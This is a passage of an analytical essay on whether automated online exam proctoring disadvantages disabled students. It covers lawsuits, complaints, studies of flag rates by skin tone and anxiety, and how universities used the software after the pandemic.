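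Disability advocates have also tried to change the bar exam outside court. In May 2023, the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund, which had represented the *Gordon* plaintiffs, filed an administrative complaint alleging that the State Bar of California systematically failed to accommodate disabled candidates (DREDF, 2023). A state law that took effect in 2025 requires the State Bar to report to the legislature each year on complaints about access to the exam, including where they arose and what accommodations it provided.

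### Does a biased flag break the law?

In *Gordon*, Beeler decided where candidates could use their accommodations, and the later rulings in *Kohn* were mostly about immunity. Nobody in either case had to show that proctoring software flagged disabled people more often than others, so neither case settles whether it does.

The US Department of Education's November 2024 guidance for schools and colleges, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an imaginary student whose vision impairment causes eye movements that proctoring software flags as suspicious. Her professor accuses her of cheating and she fails the exam. She appeals and asks not to take future tests with that software. The university ignores the request and threatens to expel her if the software flags her again. The department's civil rights office would have had reason to investigate a complaint about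 this treatment under Section 504.

The example is almost exactly the one Bergan feared, but it supports a narrower claim than Brown's. Opening an investigation is not a finding of discrimination, and the guidance did not have the force of law. The possible violation it identifies is the university's failure to provide an academic adjustment, the usual term for an accommodation in college. The guidance does not address whether the first flag was itself unlawful. The department has since rescinded the document, although Section 504 remains in force.

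A student in that position would still have a good argument, because the flag would have led to a failing grade. Turning the software off for one student would cost little, so a university with a few weeks' notice would struggle to call it an undue burden. It might argue that an unmonitored exam was fundamentally different, but it could then offer her a human proctor who knew about her eyes.

The law offers less to a student who had not disclosed a disability before the exam, and so had not asked for a modification, or to one whose instructor dismissed the flag, who might have lost only concentration. Either student could argue that the software denied disabled students meaningful access even though its rules were the same for everyone. But *Gordon* suggests that a court would want more than a difference in flag rates between disabled and nondisabled students, and the student would first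 have to find those rates. The rates used for the class of 1,000 were invented, so one side would have to produce real ones as evidence.

Federal officials have also become less receptive to arguments about unequal effects. In July 2026, K-12 Dive reported that the Education Department had rescinded its rules against policies that disproportionately harm students of a particular race without intent to discriminate. Those rules came under a different statute, so their repeal does not directly change disability law. But the department was carrying out an executive order that seeks to eliminate this kind of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order disfavors arguments like Brown's, which do not depend on intent.

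### Rights and justice

Brown did not expect the law alone to solve the problem. In the 2022 interview, Vallejo and Brown discussed two movements that Brown says people often confuse. The disability rights movement uses law and policy to change the conditions in which disabled people live. Activists, including disabled people of color, developed disability justice, which focuses more on how disability combines with racism and poverty, and on people who tend not to benefit from legal rights.

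The exam cases give this distinction some support. Berger needed a doctor to confirm her fidgeting, and Roslin had to apply in three places before one would let her leave the screen. Someone without a diagnosis, or without the money to get one, could not have done the same. Bergan had the approval but still did not get a break. Brown and colleagues' proposal to make breaks freely available would have helped all of them.

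Legal rights would still matter if an exam board refused to adopt such a policy, but enforcing them can take until long after the exam. Kohn first asked in March 2020 for accommodations on the October 2020 bar exam. When the appeals court returned his case to the lower court in October 2024, he was already a licensed attorney, and no judge had yet decided whether the State Bar had violated Title II.

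## Complaints, studies and continued use from December 2020 to 2026

On December 9, 2020, about three weeks after CDT published Brown's article, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) quoted it in a legal complaint. EPIC, a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the District of Columbia's attorney general to investigate five companies: Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2020) is mainly about privacy. EPIC accuses the companies of breaking consumer protection law by collecting more personal data than an exam requires and by judging students with secret, unproven algorithms.

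Only a few paragraphs concern disability. One quotes Brown's statement that disabled people will "by definition" move, behave and communicate in atypical ways. It also describes a student with a chronic tic disorder who gave her institution medical records because she feared that the software would mistake her mouth movements for cheating. She felt that professors who could watch footage of the tic were invading her privacy, so her concerns about disability and privacy were hard to separate.

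Examity flagged students at login if their typing rhythm differed slightly from the sample in their profile, and it did not let them see their flags. Someone whose tremor or joint pain varies from day to day could fail that check without learning why.

EPIC also accused Proctorio and Honorlock of misleading students by saying they used face detection rather than facial recognition. It relied on a 2012 report in which the Federal Trade Commission treated detection as the simplest kind of recognition, although detection does not identify anyone.

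EPIC warned the five companies that it would sue unless they collected less data, met basic standards for trustworthy AI and accepted yearly outside audits. EPIC's page on the case, *In re Online Test Proctoring Companies* (2020), lists the complaint and the warning letters but no action by the attorney general.

### The Illinois privacy suits

Students in Illinois sued Northwestern and DePaul, two private universities, under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts how private organizations collect and keep data such as face scans. The students alleged privacy violations and made no claims about disability.

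Judge Joan Lefkow dismissed the Northwestern suit in February 2022 because the act exempts financial institutions that a federal financial privacy law already covers. In FindLaw's *Doe v. Northwestern University*, she held that a university that lends significant sums to students is such an institution. Judge Robert Gettleman dismissed the DePaul suit, which concerned Respondus Monitor, on the same ground that November. In U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Powell v. DePaul University* (2022), he mentions two cases in which judges accepted the exemption in principle but let the students' suits continue because the universities had not shown that they lent enough to qualify.

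Respondus settled for $6.25 million, with an estimated $50 for each person who filed a claim, according to Top Class Actions (2023). In *BIPA Settlement*, a message to its Illinois customers, the company denied breaking the law. It said it had already spent more than $1 million on legal expenses, that students had sued nearly a dozen of its university customers, and that the case had not reached the point where a court could examine the merits.

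A similar suit might fail today, because a proctoring company working for an exempt university could argue that the exemption covers it too. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney describes a federal appeals court ruling that applied the exemption to a company that identified a financial firm's callers by their voices. In August 2026, the appeals court that covers Illinois ruled the same way about another voice-identification contractor, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026).

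A Cleveland State University student had more success challenging room scans. Fair (2023) notes in *The Problems of Panoptic Invigilation Programs as Evidence of Cheating* that a federal judge in Ohio ruled in August 2022 that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restrains government bodies, so the ruling is of little use to students at private universities.

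### Who gets flagged

None of these cases required anyone to measure how often the software flags disabled students, and no published study appears to have done so. Some reporting has overstated the evidence. Government Technology's *Virtual Testing Puts Disabled Students at a Disadvantage* attributes to CDT the claim that remote proctoring systems flag disabled students more often, but gives no rates.

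The closest measurement comes from *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), a University of Louisville study of what Respondus Monitor reported to instructors about 357 students in four large science courses in fall 2020. The researchers sorted the students by skin tone, using a photograph taken at the start of the exam. They merged six skin tone categories into three because two raters had chosen the same category for only 47 percent of a sample of photographs.

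| Average per exam | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Women with the darkest skin, of whom there were only 24, received the most flags, 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin.

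To see whether the students had behaved differently, the researchers watched the 298 recordings that still existed. They found no significant differences between groups in noise, leaving the frame or signs of cheating. Students with darker skin were slightly more likely to have light behind or beside them, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to explain the results. They saw possible cheating in 12 recordings, none of which showed Black students. The software had given eight of those 12 students a low priority for review, so an instructor who checked only the students at the top of the list would have missed most of them.

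About four fifths of the gap in flags between the darker-skinned and lighter-skinned groups came from "missing from frame" flags. Better face detection could therefore remove much of the gap, but it would not help a student flagged because of a tic.

A university could run the same comparison for disability by matching flags against its list of students with accommodations, though the list would leave out students who had never registered. The results would also be harder to interpret. The Louisville researchers could attribute the difference in flags to the software because the groups had behaved alike. Students with tics do move more, so someone would have to watch the recordings and judge how many of the flagged movements were unrelated to cheating.

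Proctorio may also differ from Respondus Monitor. *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring* (Woldeab and Brothen, 2021) found no significant difference between the suspicion and abnormality scores that Proctorio gave white and non-white students in a large introductory course at a Midwestern university. However, the study put all non-white students in one group, which could hide a gap like the one at Louisville, where the only significant difference between racial groups was between Black and white students.

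### Anxiety and concentration

Woldeab and Brothen mainly studied whether anxiety about proctoring lowers exam scores. In fall 2020, 237 of the 332 students who finished the course answered their survey. Students who felt more anxious about proctored exams scored somewhat lower on them, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.24. Worry about a false flag had almost no correlation with scores. After Woldeab and Brothen controlled for general test anxiety, the link between proctoring anxiety and final exam scores was no longer significant. They concluded that neither anxiety nor worry about flags had directly affected performance.

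That conclusion is too strong. Their main analysis adjusts for scores on three midterms, which students also took under Proctorio. If the software had made a student do worse on every exam, the low midterm scores would already account for the low final score, and anxiety would seem to make no difference. The authors acknowledge that nobody in the course took an unproctored exam for comparison.

They also played down the complaints. They reported that 6.6 percent of the class, or 22 students, described feeling anxious or worried in the course evaluation. Only 155 students filled in the evaluation, so the 22 made up 14 percent of those who answered. One of them had a diagnosed anxiety disorder and said that Proctorio was a real source of stress.

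The study did not analyze students with disabilities separately, and a small average effect could hide a large effect on a few students. An earlier study by Woldeab and Brothen suggests this. It compared 44 students whom ProctorU monitored with 587 who took the exam at a testing center. Among the ProctorU students, those with more test anxiety did worse, but this pattern held mostly among those with high anxiety scores.

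In a paper published in November 2025, Kwapisz and colleagues analyzed their interviews with 16 disabled American students who had official accommodations and had recently taken a monitored exam. Seven said that monitoring had hurt their concentration, either because it made them anxious or because they were busy controlling their movements. One student with ADHD tried to sit still and look straight ahead, but her hands flapped more as she grew more anxious, and she eventually had a panic attack. Another student couldn't find a way to tell the proctor that she needed to change a wet diaper, so she finished the exam sitting in it.

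A third student uses a screen magnifier and leans toward the screen to see. A live proctor ended her exam halfway through because she had reached the limit on flags. When she explained why she was moving, the proctor said they were only following procedure. She retook the exam with a more lenient proctor, who flagged her less often. She moved for the same reason both times, so the proctor's strictness mattered as much here as any algorithm.

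She also believed that she received more flags than her classmates, based on comparing notes with them after tests. The study has no better measure of how often students were flagged. Kwapisz and colleagues say that their findings do not generalize. They also counted lock-down browsers and monitored testing centers as online proctoring, so some of the complaints do not concern automated flags.

Not all of the students wanted the monitoring to stop. Most understood why colleges used it, and some said they had stopped noticing it. One student persuaded their college's disability office to let them take exams without video.

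### A case built on eye movements

C. Christine Fair, a professor at Georgetown University, has spent more than a decade investigating suspected cheating for its honor council. During the pandemic she took on a case in which an instructor had accused a student of cheating on several quizzes. The only evidence was that the student kept looking away from the screen, often up and to her right, and that the software, Panopto, had flagged it.

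Fair watched hours of recordings and told the instructor that people commonly look away when trying to remember something. The instructor pointed out that the student had looked away most on the quizzes where she scored lowest, and had spent the most time on the questions where she looked away. The instructor took this to mean that she was searching for answers she did not know.

Fair thought she was trying to recall them and running out of time. That explains the low scores at least as well as cheating does, since a student who had found the answers should have done better. The instructor had shown that the student found some questions hard, which would be true whether or not she cheated.

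Fair supports her reading with research on eye movements. In several studies, people moved their eyes about twice as often when searching long-term memory as during tasks that did not require it. Looking away seems to help by shutting out distractions. The experiments show that a glance away from the screen is weak evidence of cheating, but most of them did not involve exams on a screen, so they cannot show how many flags are false.

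Fair does not say that the student was disabled and does not report the outcome. Her argument is broader than Brown's because it applies to anyone who has to think during an exam. It also helps disabled students, because a college that refused to find anyone guilty based on eye movements alone would protect a student with an undisclosed eye condition.

### Cheating and access

Cheating seems to be common in online exams. *How Common is Cheating in Online Exams* (Newton and Essex, 2023) reviewed surveys that asked students whether they had cheated. Times Higher Education reported that across 19 surveys with more than 4,600 participants, 54.7 percent admitted to cheating during the pandemic, compared with 29.9 percent before it. Newton thought the true rate was probably higher because people underreport misconduct.

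A flag is more likely to be correct when more students cheat. In the invented class of 1,000, 5 percent cheated, and 12 percent of the flags on disabled students and 30 percent of those on other students were correct. If 30 percent had cheated, and the software's rates of flagging cheaters and honest students had stayed the same, those figures would have been 53 and 77 percent. Honest disabled students would still have been flagged at three times the rate of other honest students.

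The example also assumes that the software catches 80 percent of cheats, and the one controlled test of Proctorio in this literature suggests that this is too high. At the University of Twente in the Netherlands, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, put its detection rate at "very close to zero". They asked six of 30 computing students to cheat and five others to act nervously while working honestly. With only six cheats in the test, a system that caught a third of all cheats would still miss all six about one time in eleven. Even so, the result gives colleges little reason to trust the flags.

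Most of the Twente students still expected proctoring to deter cheating, and the researchers compared proctoring to a placebo. The evidence that it deters cheating is thin. Marano et al. write that there is "some, albeit limited" evidence that students report less cheating when someone or something is monitoring them. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19* looked for suspicious patterns in grades in a Dutch economics program and found no convincing sign that students cheated more in proctored online exams than in proctored exams held in person. If proctoring works mainly because students believe it works, a college could keep much of the benefit while turning off the settings that flag disabled students, though the deterrent might weaken once students found out.

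Remote exams also help people who cannot easily travel. Fair, who is otherwise hostile to the software, accepts that it may open courses to working adults, parents and people with limited mobility. Some students would rather have monitoring than no exam. In *Medical Students’ Perspectives on Online Proctoring During Remote Digital Progress Test*, 45.2 percent of respondents approved of proctoring, and 77.1 percent said they would approve if it guaranteed no delay to their studies.

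There is some evidence that disabled students benefit from online exams in particular. *Online exams buffer the anxiety-procrastination-achievement pathway for distance learners with disabilities* reports that procrastination was associated with lower grades among these learners, but less strongly in online exams than in face-to-face ones. This supports letting people take exams online, with or without proctoring software. It supports proctoring only where a college would otherwise require everyone to take exams in person, as California's bar examiners required of the *Gordon* plaintiffs.

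### Calls to restrict or abandon the software

People who accept Brown's concerns disagree about what to do. EPIC quoted Brown but asked the companies for limits and audits, which would let them stay in business. Kwapisz and colleagues want designers to build in accessibility and privacy from the start. Swauger told instructors to stop using the software, and CDT came to support a ban.

Fair comes close to calling for a ban, writing that there is an argument for not using these programs at all. She asks universities to reopen every case in which eye movements were the only evidence and clear the students. She also cites Phillip Dawson, who writes about online cheating and advises colleges to treat proctoring as a last resort and offer another assessment to anyone who is uncomfortable with it. A university could clear past students without settling how biased the software is, and would suffer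 little beyond some embarrassment.

Brown's proposed replacements for the software are less convincing. One is to have staff watch small groups of students over a video call, but staff could still misread a tic. Another is to set open-book exams that test problem solving, which would let disabled students move, rest and use their own tools without arousing suspicion. This proposal is weaker now that students can give such questions to a chatbot.

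### Use since the pandemic

Many universities kept online exams after the pandemic without monitoring them. In Britain, researchers sent universities freedom-of-information requests about exams held after pandemic restrictions ended in July 2021. According to Times Higher Education's *Most universities still use online exams despite cheating fears*, 93 of the 119 universities that replied still used online exams. Sixty-one did not monitor any online exams that counted toward a grade, and only nine monitored all of them.

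Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, which had used Proctorio, appears to have stopped online proctoring for almost all students. The university's *Online Proctoring* allows an exception for students whose program requires them to study abroad, but the faculty must apply to the executive board for it.

Elsewhere, automated proctoring has become a routine part of administration. In its guidance for instructors who use Honorlock, Ohio State University, where Madison Tracy was a student, says that most disabled students should be able to take these exams if the instructor plans ahead. It also warns that Honorlock may flag behavior that a student's accommodations allow. An instructor cannot exempt one student from an exam's settings. Six years after Brown's article, a student whose accommodation conflicts with a setting therefore needs another form of proctoring or an exam without Honorlock,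 and may still have to arrange this in advance.

Worry about AI-written answers gives colleges a new reason to monitor exams, though there are no good figures on whether it has increased demand for proctoring. The student with the screen magnifier told Kwapisz and colleagues that she understood why instructors used proctoring, because people in her major openly said they were using ChatGPT for their work. She only wished the system could distinguish her accommodations from cheating.

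The worry justifies some settings better than others. A lock-down browser should stop students from opening a chatbot in another window, though it may also block assistive technology that some need. It cannot stop students from using a phone, which a webcam may or may not detect.
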